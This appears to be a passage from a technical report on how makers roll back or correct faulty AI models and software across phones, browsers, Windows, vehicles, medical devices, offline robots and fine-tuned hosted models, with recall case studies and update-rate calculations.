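Putting an old model back in a later version of iOS could cause trouble in other companies' apps. Apple advises developers to write separate prompts for different versions of the model if they need to, and its sample code chooses a prompt based on the iOS version. Phones on iOS 26.4 or later get the new prompt, and phones on 26.0 to 26.3 get the old one. If Apple had found a serious fault in the new model and put the old one back in iOS 26.5, an app that followed the sample code would have sent the old model a prompt written for the new one. The developer would have had to correct the app as well.

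### Models inside apps

An app can also use its own model. In June 2026 Apple made this easier by letting apps use any language model, on the device or on a server, through the same programming interface as Apple's own models.

If the weights are part of the app, the developer has to release a new version of the whole app to change them, even just to restore the old weights. The developer can avoid this by keeping the weights on a server and having the app download them separately. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommends this for adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter Apple's model, because each takes up about 160 MB and works only with certain versions of iOS.

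Some phones never get the corrected app because their operating system is too old to run it. In *Considerations for New iOS Versions*, Smith (2025) discussed whether the next version of Widgetsmith, an iPhone app, should require iOS 18. People with an older iOS could have kept the app but would have received no more updates or fixes. Nine months after iOS 18 came out, 86.5 per cent of Widgetsmith's users had it, so the change would have left about 13 per cent on the existing version.

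If that version had contained a faulty model, those users would have kept the fault until they updated iOS itself. A developer in this position can release the fix for older systems too, but has to build and test it on those systems.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Chrome uses a small language model, Gemini Nano, for jobs such as summarising text and detecting scams. The browser manages the model itself, as Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains:

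1. A website or browser feature asks for the model for the first time.
2. Chrome tests the computer's graphics chip and downloads a larger or smaller version of the model to suit it.
3. Each time the browser starts, Chrome checks for a newer version.
4. If there is one, Chrome downloads it while the old model keeps working, then switches to the new one without a restart.

This makes it convenient to correct a faulty model, since most users don't have to do anything. But a person who leaves Chrome open for two weeks may not get the correction until they restart it. They probably won't know which version of the model they have, because Chrome shows it only on a diagnostic page and hides it from websites.

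Chrome's local AI model takes up about 4 GB, and a computer needs about 20 GB of free space to install it, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026). Chrome downloads the whole model for every update, even if only some of the weights have changed. At 20 megabits per second, a 4 GB download takes about 27 minutes.

Google does not mention keeping the old model after the switch or describe any way for a user or website to return to it. Google could probably send out the old weights as a new version, but every computer would have to download all 4 GB again.

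Removing the model is quicker. An organisation that manages its employees' browsers can set a policy that disables the feature, and Chrome then deletes the model. Chrome can do this even while a website is in the middle of a task that uses the model. If the organisation allows the feature again, Chrome downloads the model only when a website or app asks for it.

Individual users have not always had this control. In October 2025 one user turned off every related setting he could find and deleted the model's folder, but Chrome downloaded the model again. A Google engineer replied that there was no way to prevent this, according to Steiner and vvanglro hulk's *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (2025). By August 2026 users could turn off Chrome's on-device AI in its settings. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes Google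 as saying that the same model helps to detect scams, so a user who turns it off because of one bad summary may also lose some protection against scams.

### AI components in Windows

Microsoft combines two of these routes. Its small language model, Phi Silica, comes with Windows on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models, but Microsoft can update it separately from the rest of Windows. According to Microsoft's *KB5090933*, Windows Update downloads and installs the new version automatically, replacing the previous one. It is unclear whether the PC keeps a copy of the old model.

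A PC must already have the latest monthly update for Windows 11 before it can receive a corrected model. An organisation that holds back Windows updates to test them may therefore hold back the corrected model unintentionally. Microsoft publishes separate packages for different processors, such as *KB5090933* for PCs with AMD chips and *KB5124880* for those with Intel chips. If a fault affected both, Microsoft would have to correct and test both packages.

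Users may not be able to remove the model themselves. In August 2026 Notebookcheck counted nine AI components in Windows 11 and found that users could remove only one, an image generator. But Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* had earlier described a test version of Windows with an "Uninstall" button for Phi Silica. Microsoft may have dropped the button or not yet released it to everyone.

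### Apple's suspension of news summaries

Apple's withdrawal of a faulty AI feature in January 2025 shows how slowly a correction can reach users when it depends on a system update. In late 2024, Apple had introduced optional notification summaries, which worked only on the newest iPhones. Willison's (2024) understanding was that a model on the phone wrote them. In December, some users received a summary under the BBC's logo falsely saying that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this.

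The BBC complained to Apple that month but got no response until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple then promised an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Journalists' organisations thought this was not enough, because labelling a false headline does not correct it, and the mistakes continued.

Apple then decided to stop summarising notifications from news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported the change on 16 January, the day it appeared in a test version of iOS 18.3. The public release followed on 27 January, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025). This was about six weeks after the false headline about Mangione. Apple tested the update and prepared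 it for release during the last 11 days of that period.

Apple had no earlier, reliable version of the summaries to restore, because the feature was new. Turning it off for some kinds of app was the closest thing to a rollback, but the method was rather crude. According to heise online's *iOS 18.3*, Apple identified news apps by their App Store category, and testers found that some apps' notifications were still summarized because of how the store classified them.

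The public update helped only people who installed it. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) also reported that Apple would suspend the feature through its next software update, and Apple announced no other way to turn it off centrally. A phone still on iOS 18.2 therefore probably kept summarising the news until its owner installed iOS 18.3 or switched the summaries off. There seems to be no public account of how many phones this affected or for how long.

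Some owners had reasons to wait, because the update also changed the calculator, the calendar and the camera's AI features. People who only wanted to stop false headlines had to accept all of these changes. In the most popular comment under MacRumors' report, a reader asked what the update would break.

Apple brought news summaries back in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26. Users could now choose which categories of app had summaries, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025).

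### What a remote switch could have changed

A remote switch for the feature would have let Apple stop news summaries on iOS 18.2 phones sooner, without a system update. Microsoft has a similar system, Known Issue Rollback, which once sent a setting to 145 million devices in less than a day.

A remote off switch would have reached nearly all the phones that were still producing false headlines, because a phone without an internet connection would not have received any news alerts to summarise. A switch is less effective for on-device models that are used offline. A translation app used on a plane, for example, can keep making the same mistake without connecting to its developer's servers.

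Apple recommends a similar method to developers who use its language model. Correcting a prompt written into an app's code requires a new release of the app. If the prompt is on the developer's server, the app can fetch the current version each time it starts, so the developer can roll back a bad prompt without a new release. The app also saves a copy for offline use, so a phone without a connection keeps using the bad prompt.

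A switch can also turn off too much. If Apple had turned off the whole language model to stop the false headlines, it would have disabled unrelated features in other companies' apps. A separate switch for each feature avoids this but gives Apple more combinations to test.

### Ten million devices, one correction

When there is no switch, the maker has to wait for devices to update. A simple formula gives the number still faulty after t days:

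devices left = N × (1 − p)^t

Here N is the initial number of faulty devices and p is the share of the remaining ones that update each day. If p is 30 per cent, 70 per cent of the devices are still faulty after one day and 49 per cent after two. After a week, 0.7^7, or about 8 per cent, are still faulty. For 10 million devices, that is more than 820,000.

The formula is too optimistic beyond the first week. It predicts only about 68,000 devices still to update after two weeks, and about 225 after 30 days. The real numbers are higher because some devices update much more readily than others. A phone charged every night near good Wi-Fi may update on the first day, but a tablet in a drawer may not connect for months. Other devices lack the storage for the update, or have owners who keep postponing it.

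The devices that are easiest to update do so first, so the ones that remain are increasingly the difficult ones. Suppose that 8 million of the 10 million devices have a 37 per cent chance of updating each day and the other 2 million have a 2 per cent chance. On the first day 30 per cent of all the devices update, just as in the simple model, but the two models soon diverge:

| Days after the correction | Left if every device has a 30% daily chance | Left if 2 million rarely update |
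|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| 7 | 824,000 | 2,050,000 |
| 14 | 68,000 | 1,520,000 |
| 30 | 225 | 1,090,000 |

After a month, more than a million devices still have the fault, and almost all of them are in the group that rarely updates. A maker could not tell from the first day's figures alone which of the two situations it was in.

### How quickly iPhones update

Measured figures for iPhones and iPads are closer to the pessimistic column, and in some ways worse. TelemetryDeck, which sells analytics to app developers, uses data from apps to track which versions of iOS people use. Its *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026) first shows iOS 26.6 among the most used versions in the last week of July 2026. In early September, more than five weeks later, that version's share was a little over 60 per cent. This is equivalent to only 2 or 3 per cent of the remaining devices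 updating each day.

At the end of October, three months after iOS 26.6 came out, nearly 12 per cent of devices still used iOS 26.5. TelemetryDeck also found, in *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), that 6.56 per cent of devices were on an earlier major version, iOS 18, more than a year after the release of iOS 26. Some of those devices may have been too old to run anything newer.

These figures are a rough guide to how a fix would spread. TelemetryDeck's data come mostly from American and European apps, many by small developers, and probably leave out phones that nobody is using. None of the updates was an emergency, and a phone maker can influence how quickly people install an update. TelemetryDeck suspects that Apple began to push new versions harder with iOS 26.2. That version reached 67 per cent in February 2026, while the two before it peaked at about 36 and 44 per cent.

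The share of all devices that have installed a correction can also exaggerate the problem, because many devices without the correction may never have had the fault. About 68 per cent of iPhones had iOS 18 in January 2025, four months after its release, according to Neowin's *Apple reveals iOS 18 update market share four months after release*. Apple was suspending its news summaries that month. Nearly a third of iPhones could not have shown a false summary, because they still ran a system without the feature.

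The people who received the summaries had installed a recent version of iOS within about three months. They probably installed the next one faster than average too, so false headlines may have disappeared sooner than TelemetryDeck's figures suggest.

### Faults in a hosted model's local program

Even a hosted model often needs a program on the user's computer, and the provider can't repair that program by changing the model. Anthropic had this problem soon after it launched Claude Code. The Claude models run on servers, but programmers install Claude Code on their own machines, where it can update itself.

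According to Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware*, a fault in Claude Code's automatic updater changed the permissions on system folders for users who had installed the tool with administrator rights, and some of their computers became unstable or stopped working. Users reported having to set up a rescue instance, a working system from which they could repair the broken one.

Anthropic removed the faulty commands, which protected other computers but did not repair those already broken. It linked to a troubleshooting guide for the broken ones. Anthropic's *Common installation issues* gives steps for repairing a Linux computer after a command has changed its system permissions, although it does not name the updater as a cause. The user restarts the computer, holds down Shift to open a menu, chooses recovery mode and types a series of commands to restore the permissions.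 If that fails, the user has to start the computer from a USB stick.

Linux users normally run commands as administrator through a program called sudo, which won't run if its own permissions are wrong. On such a computer, the fault can therefore disable the tool the user needs to correct it, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers before they could download its replacement.

Another fault in Claude Code spread through a changelog that the program fetches from the internet. On 7 January 2026, Anthropic added a date to the heading of the latest entry. According to mldangelo, Claude Code tried to read the whole heading as a version number, failed and would not start. Users who had stayed on an older version were also affected, because their copies fetched the same changelog. Anthropic removed the date within two hours, and the correction could reach every copy through the same file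 as quickly as the fault had.

In March 2026, Anthropic used both a switch and an update to deal with a fault in Claude Desktop, its app for PCs. When clocks went forward in the United States, the app got stuck looking for tasks scheduled during the skipped hour. Anthropic switched off scheduled tasks while it worked on a fix, according to AI Productivity's *Claude Desktop Hit by Infinite Loop Bug During Daylight Saving Time Switch*. It had a new version ready about two hours after it began investigating, but users still had to install it.

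Programmers can turn off Claude Code's automatic updates, which protects them from a bad release but also delays fixes for faults they already have. Since 2026, administrators have also been able to set the oldest and newest versions that employees may use, and a copy outside that range closes on startup, according to Anthropic (2026). If the newest version is faulty, an administrator can block it and have employees return to an approved one. The update and installation commands still work in a blocked copy, so the user can replace it.

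## Models built into vehicles, robots and medical devices

An embedded model runs inside a machine with a physical function, such as a car or a robot arm. The maker can often send a correction over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. But the machine may be in the middle of a job when the correction arrives, and stopping it suddenly can be more dangerous than letting it run the faulty version for a few more minutes.

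### Waiting for a safe moment

A chatbot provider can change models between two messages in a conversation, but a carmaker normally has to wait until a car is parked to change its driving software, because the software can't restart while the car is moving.

Suppose a carmaker discovers at 8 a.m. that its new driving model sometimes makes cars brake for no reason. Of its 100,000 cars, 15,000 are on the road and must finish their journeys before going back to the old version. Many of the other 85,000 can go back immediately, if they have a connection and enough charge and nobody is about to drive them.

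A carmaker could switch off a faulty driving feature while cars are moving, which is quicker than replacing the software. But if the model is steering at that moment, the car has to give control to a driver who may be looking at a phone. The feature should stay on until the driver has taken over.

Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a machine can wait without hurting anyone. A delivery robot on a pavement may only need to stand still, but if it is halfway across a road, it has to keep moving. A robot arm may have to put down whatever it is holding before it restarts. A pump that gives a patient a drug may have to keep running at its last setting until a nurse has connected another one.

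An older model also has to suit the machine as it is now. If a garage has replaced a car's camera with a newer type, the older model may misinterpret the new camera's pictures because it was trained only on pictures from the old type.

### False braking in Teslas

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent FSD Beta 10.3, a test version of its driver-assistance software, over the air to a limited group of customers. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking when there was nothing to avoid, which could cause the car behind to hit them.

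The fault was in the communication between two chips. One of them, which runs neural networks that interpret video, could be in a low-power mode while the car was parked. When the car woke up, the chips could lose contact, and the networks then ran irregularly and misjudged how nearby vehicles were moving. Tesla corrected the communication and did not report any change to the networks' weights.

Within hours of the first reports, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others it turned off collision warnings and emergency braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or did both. Tesla did not say how many cars went back to older software.

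Turning off emergency braking stopped the false alarms but removed a protection against real collisions. This was probably reasonable for a day or so, since the drivers could still brake. It would be much harder to justify in a car without a driver.

Tesla's engineers found the cause and wrote a corrected version by Sunday evening, tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. They turned the safety features back on as each car installed the new version. Tesla therefore rolled back at least some cars to give itself time to roll forward. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been about the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

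Tesla first filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) with the US road-safety regulator on 29 October, four days after releasing the correction. It counted 11,704 affected cars, of which all but 17 had installed the correction. In December Tesla raised the total to 11,728 and reported that every car had been on the corrected version or a later one by 12 November. Tesla did not explain why the last few took longer, but they may have been parked without a connection.

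### Rivian's broken displays

Rivian, which makes electric pickup trucks and SUVs, sent out the wrong build of an update on 13 November 2023. The build had the wrong security certificate, a digital credential used to check that software is genuine. The installation stopped partway and left most of the car's infotainment system, including its main display, unusable.

A broken display can be a safety problem because many modern cars have few physical buttons. According to Rivian's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023), a faulty update may have left drivers unable to control the defroster and clear a fogged or icy windscreen. Rivian noticed the problem within two hours and cancelled the update, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it.

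Rivian's head of software, Wassym Bensaid, warned at first that physical repair might be necessary in some cases, in a post that Electrek reproduced. 404 Media reported that the trucks would need to go to a workshop, but later changed its headline because they did not.

In early reports, some owners thought their vehicles were completely dead, while others still had a working instrument display and camera. Bensaid told Electrek that a dead vehicle would have needed a service visit, while a mobile technician could probably have repaired one that partly worked. His team then found that the phone app and the vehicle's critical systems were still running, and used them to send a repair to the damaged system.

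Rivian released the repair on 15 November. Owners started it from the app, or called Rivian's service line if they didn't use the app. By 19 November all 1,463 vehicles had the new software, and Rivian's filing mentions no workshop repairs.

The two cases differ on the fourth of the five conditions for an easy rollback, which is that each copy can carry out the order without a person present. Tesla's cars braked at the wrong times, but their software was still running and could accept new instructions. In Rivian's vehicles, the update had damaged the system that engineers needed to repair, so they had to find another way to access it and ask owners to start the repair.

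The distinction mattered less than it did for CrowdStrike's customers. Rivian could repair the vehicles remotely because enough of each one worked independently of the display. Similarly, a working virtual machine can be used to repair another one's disk. If the fault had also disabled the vehicles' connection or the systems that delivered the repair, 1,463 owners might have needed a technician or a tow truck.

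Rivian also finished its repairs sooner. Its last vehicle was repaired within four days of Rivian releasing its correction, whereas Tesla's last few took up to 18 days. This may be because a blank screen gave Rivian owners an obvious reason to start the repair, while Tesla owners who had never experienced false braking might not have known that anything was wrong.

### A fleet with one owner

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can correct a faulty release without persuading anyone to install the fix, because it owns all its robotaxis, knows which software each one runs and decides when each one is in service.

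On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day Waymo changed the maps and weather-related controls for all 3,791 affected vehicles to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

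A rollback would probably not have helped. The filing doesn't link the fault to a particular release, so older versions may have handled floods just as badly. Restricting where the cars could drive worked without a better model. This restriction resembles a chatbot provider banning some uses of a hosted model.

Waymo used the same method for roadworks. Its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times on two days in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars operate more safely around closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

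This time Waymo also changed the driving software to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. The company began updating its cars on 16 June, started to resume freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

A company that sells cars could hardly keep thousands of customers off freeways for five weeks, because some would have no other practical way to get to work and many would demand compensation. Waymo's passengers, by contrast, could take a slower route or another taxi.

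Waymo also avoided most of the recall paperwork because it owned its vehicles and had no outside owners or dealers to notify. A US carmaker normally has to write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of reporting a defect, and write again if the remedy wasn't ready the first time.

### When the update doesn't cure the fault

Waymo's freeway problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

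California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. On 19 November the company filed a new recall covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy and had no reports of collisions or injuries from these incidents (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Its cars continued to operate on city streets (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

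In May, Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway trips, and the company resumed them when it was satisfied with the new software. In November, because of the Californian ban, Waymo also needed the state's agreement to end the restriction, much as Anthropic needed the US government's agreement before it could turn Fable 5 back on.

An earlier Waymo recall raises the same doubt about whether an update worked. Some of its cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on while the lights were still flashing, when children might be crossing. All the affected vehicles had new software by the time Waymo filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that December.

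In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that software had solved the problem, because most known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations for this since March 2026.

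Going back to the pre-recall software would not help, because cars running it drove past school buses too. A restriction would also be much more disruptive than the one on freeways. School buses use ordinary streets, so Waymo might have to suspend service in whole neighbourhoods every morning and afternoon.

### How many recalled cars get repaired

When a vehicle maker issues a safety recall in the United States, it reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tells owners and offers a free remedy, which may be a software update. Most recalls still require a visit to a dealer, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Federal law does not require private owners to have the repair done.

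Many recalled cars go unrepaired for more than a year. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) puts the average completion rate for major carmakers' recalls from 2018 to 2022 at 62.1 per cent, measured about 15 months after a remedy became available. That leaves 37.9 per cent of cars unrepaired, far more than the roughly 11 per cent of phones left uncorrected after a month in the previous section's pessimistic calculation.

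Persistent reminders can raise the repair rate. Faulty Takata airbags killed 27 people in the United States and injured more than 400. During the recall, manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly, worked with insurers and independent garages, and sometimes offered towing or a loan car. Their repair rate reached almost 80 per cent, according to GAO.

The recalls that Tesla, Rivian and Waymo completed over the air were much faster:

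| | Tesla, 2021 | Rivian, 2023 | Waymo freeway recall, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 11,728 | 1,463 | 3,871 |
| First measure | Features off, older software, or both | Update cancelled | Freeway driving restricted |
| Lasting remedy | New software | New software | New software |
| Time from the remedy's release to the last vehicle | Up to 18 days | Up to 4 days | 13 days |

These three recalls don't represent over-the-air repairs in general, because the vehicles were easier to reach than most. Tesla's customers had joined a test programme, Rivian's vehicles were at most about two years old and Waymo owned its fleet. Other carmakers may have to reach cars whose third owner has never installed the maker's app, or whose built-in modem stopped working when a mobile company closed an old network. NHTSA found that the age of the oldest car in a recall, the manufacturer and the wait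 for a remedy all affect the completion rate.

NHTSA's average combines different kinds of remedy and gives large recalls more weight, so a successful small over-the-air recall can have little effect on it. For example, if a maker repairs 60 per cent of the million cars in one recall in workshops and all 10,000 cars in another over the air, its combined rate is only 60.4 per cent.

The rate itself is a simple fraction:

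completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Suppose a maker recalls 1,000 cars, of which 100 have been scrapped, and repairs 600. Scrapped cars are excluded, so its completion rate is 600 ÷ 900, or about 67 per cent. The numerator also includes cars that a dealer inspected and found didn't need repair. NHTSA relies on manufacturers for these numbers and can't verify them independently.

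A high completion rate is good evidence that owners received the remedy, but not that it worked. Completion of Waymo's school-bus recall had in effect reached 100 per cent before most of the incidents that NHTSA is now investigating. A fix to an embedded model is harder to check than a new airbag, because the model may behave correctly in hundreds of situations and fail in one that nobody tested.

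### Rules for failed vehicle updates

UN Regulation 156 sets requirements for vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. It requires vehicles to be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway.

The regulation also requires a car to have enough power for both the update and a possible recovery before installation begins. If driving during the installation could be unsafe, the maker has to show how it will prevent the car from being driven.

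A car with A/B slots can meet the first requirement by starting from its old copy of the software. The maker may choose the safe state instead, which can mean that the car won't drive. A car in its owner's driveway can be safe in that state but may still need a tow.

The requirement to recover applies to updates that fail to install. Rivian's update stopped partway through installation, so it would have been a good example if the regulation had applied to it. Tesla's update installed normally and caused false braking afterwards. A car can't recover from that kind of fault automatically unless something in it detects that the braking is wrong, so the maker still has to notice the problem and send an instruction.

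### Returning a medical device to an older model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a company that significantly changes a device may need another review. This is awkward for AI models, which developers often want to retrain, so US law lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it wants to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

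Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The FDA has reviewed version 1, and the company's plan allows retraining the model on scans from more hospitals. The company releases versions 2 and 3 under the plan. Version 3 turns out to miss some strokes, so the company wants to go back to version 2.

Version 2 has already passed the planned tests and worked in hospitals, which is a strong argument for restoring it. But the plan may not cover returning to an earlier version. FDA guidance on software changes generally doesn't require a new application for a change made only to return a device to its most recently cleared specification. It is less clear how that applies to version 2, which was never cleared separately. The company could avoid this doubt by including the return in its original plan, along with the tests an older version must pass before hospitals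 use it again.

These tests matter because the hospitals may have changed since they last used version 2. If a hospital has bought a scanner that produces sharper images, version 2 may be less accurate on those images than on the old scanner's. The company might have to restore version 2 in most hospitals and switch the software off in the rest.

US rules on medical-device recalls distinguish corrections, which repair or adjust a device where it is, from removals, which take it somewhere else. A manufacturer could correct stroke software overnight through hospitals' networks, but a pump with a faulty sensor might have to go back to the factory.

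Counts of corrections and removals don't show how many AI devices a maker was able to repair remotely, because a correction can also be made on site. If a technician visits 200 hospitals and repairs one device at each with a USB stick, all 200 repairs are corrections as long as the devices stay in place.

Hospitals would also have to check what version 3 had missed. If 200 hospitals had each used it on ten scans a day for six days, doctors would have to recheck 12,000 scans. At five minutes per scan, that would take 1,000 hours, even if the rollback itself took one night.

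### Machines kept offline

Some embedded models run on machines that rarely or never connect to the internet. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model for two-armed robots that runs on the robot and can work without a network. Running the model locally is useful where connections are poor, and it avoids the delay of sending camera images to a server and waiting for instructions.

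A factory may keep its robots offline to protect trade secrets or stop intruders from taking control of them. The maker of the model then can't roll back a faulty release remotely. It can publish the older version and tell its customers, but someone at the factory has to carry the file in and install it on each robot. If the factory bought its robots through a dealer, the maker may not even know whom to tell.

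Machines that connect occasionally have a more predictable delay. Suppose a shipping company has cleaning robots on 12 ships, and each ship docks every three weeks. If the port dates are evenly spread, a robot waits ten or eleven days on average for a correction, and the last one waits about three weeks. The crew can switch a robot off sooner if the company can reach them by radio or satellite phone.

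Being offline also protects a machine from faulty releases, as it protected the computers that were disconnected when CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file. A factory that installs new models by hand can try each one on a single robot for a week and keep a copy of the old one. If the robot starts dropping things, the factory's own staff can restore the old model without waiting for the maker.

The maker could give each version of the model an expiry date, after which the robot stops working until someone installs a new file. With a 90-day limit, no robot could run a faulty version for more than 90 days. But good versions would expire too, so a ship delayed at sea could lose the use of a robot that was working well.

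## Fine-tuned models when the base model is reverted

A provider can switch off a fine-tuned model on its own servers as quickly as any other hosted model. Replacing it with an earlier version that works is harder. The provider tested the earlier base model before releasing it, but probably nobody has tested it with the changes a customer made later.

A customer that has fine-tuned more than one base model avoids this problem. For example, an insurer might fine-tune version 7 of a base model to sort claims in March, and version 8 in June. If version 8 is faulty, the insurer can return to its March model, which it tested and used for three months, as long as the provider still runs version 7. A competitor that signed up in June and fine-tuned only version 8 has no earlier model to return to.

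### Adding a customer's changes to a base

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Many customers use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base's weights alone and trains an adapter. For each table of weights that the adapter modifies, the formula is:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is the table in the base model, and W is the table that the fine-tuned model uses. Training sets the numbers in two much smaller tables, B and A. The computer multiplies B by A to get a table the same size as W₀, then adds that table to W₀ number by number to get W.

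A base table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million weights. An adapter made up of B, with 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,000 columns, contains 128,000 weights, or 0.8 per cent as many. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the base in memory and combine it with a different adapter for each customer.

A single weight shows what happens when the base changes. Say it is 2.0 in the base and the customer's training adds 0.5, so the fine-tuned model uses 2.5. The provider then finds a fault and replaces the base with a version in which this weight is 1.7. The customer can:

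- keep 2.5, along with the fault;
- add the old change to the new base, which gives 2.2, a value nobody has tested;
- train a new adapter on the new base and test the result.

The second option takes minutes and needs no training, but the result may not suit the task. Training produced +0.5 because that worked with 2.0 and with the values all the other weights had at the time. If the task only needs this weight to be somewhat higher than in the base, 2.2 may be fine. If it needs a value of about 2.5, then 2.2 is too low, and new training would add 0.8. The customer can't tell which is true without testing, and a real model has billions of weights that affect one another.

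The customer could also use the corrected base model without an adapter and put more instructions in the prompt. Google Cloud recommends trying this first when customers move to a newer Gemini model, because the newer model may be good enough without fine-tuning.

### Merged adapters

Some developers merge the adapter into the base by doing the addition once and storing only the result. The model then answers slightly faster because the computer no longer handles the adapter separately. In the example, the merged file contains 2.5 but not 2.0 or 0.5.

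A developer who still has the exact base model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's weights to recover the changes made by fine-tuning. Without that base, nobody can tell whether a weight of 2.5 was 2.0 plus a change of 0.5 or 1.9 plus a change of 0.6. Developers also often round weights to save memory, which can permanently erase small changes. If a file stores one decimal place, a weight that training moved from 2.0 to 2.04 is stored as 2.0.

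A developer who fine-tunes every weight directly is in the same position, because there was never a separate adapter. In either case, it takes little effort to keep the adapter file, if there is one, and a copy of the base model or at least an exact record of it, and the developer should do so.

### Apple's one adapter per model

For iOS 26, Apple published a training toolkit for each version of its on-device model. Developers had to train a separate adapter with each toolkit to support people on different system versions. Apple also told developers to test each adapter, including for safety, on every model version it was meant for, and warned that adapters were unsuitable for some apps because they had to be retrained for system updates.

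The system checks that an adapter matches the base model. In 2025, a Mac running a test version of macOS 26 rejected a developer's newly trained adapter as incompatible with the current base. The check is inconvenient, but it prevents people from unknowingly using an untested combination, like 2.2 in the example.

The last adapter toolkit does not work with iOS 27, and Apple has since dropped support for adapters from that release on, according to a reply on Apple's forum (*Adapter Training Toolkit*). Another reply, in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, suggests a newer framework called Core AI. An app that relied on an adapter therefore needs another method on phones with iOS 27, even though nothing was wrong with the adapter or the model it was made for.

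### When a provider retires the base

Providers of hosted models publish terms for fine-tuned models whose base model is due to be retired. These terms cover planned retirements with notice, not sudden faults. They still matter in an emergency because they determine which older fine-tuned models a customer can run and whether it can train a new one.

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as their base models. It plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it lists the notice date for these two as 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown.

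OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and active customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. If somebody found a serious fault in GPT-4.1 on 8 January, a customer could keep its fine-tuned model for six more days but could not use the service to train a replacement.

Google made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The release includes checkpoints from different points in a training run, so customers can return to an earlier stage of their own fine-tuning. But they can't move a tuned model to a newer Gemini. They have to run a new training job, and Google Cloud advises against reusing the old settings.

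Google once offered a more convenient route. Google Cloud's reference page *Method* describes a command to "rebase" a tuned model from Gemini 1.0 to 1.5, or from the older bison family to Gemini. Customers could change the training settings in the same request, which suggests that Google retrained the model instead of transferring the changes from the earlier tuning.

A tuned Gemini model seems to expire with its base. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, Cristobal reported that his model was set to expire on the day its base was due to be discontinued. He asked whether he would have to pay for the training again each time this happened. The reply on Google's forum did not answer that, but Google's migration guide implies that he would.

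AWS first marks a retiring base model as "Legacy", usually for six months but for some models only 45 days, according to its *Model lifecycle*. During that time customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on it, but they can still use or redeploy models they have already fine-tuned. After the end-of-life date, requests to the base model fail. AWS urges customers with fine-tuned models to move before then, so those models presumably stop working too.

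The same rule applies to older models on AWS. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct became Legacy in three American regions on 30 September 2026 and reaches its end of life there on 30 March 2027. A customer who finds a fault in its own fine-tuning between those dates can return to an earlier fine-tuned version but can't fine-tune the base model again.

AWS also warns that customers may lose access to a Legacy model after 15 days without using it. Customers who keep one only as a backup could therefore lose it. Sending it a few test questions every week should prevent this and would also show that it still works.

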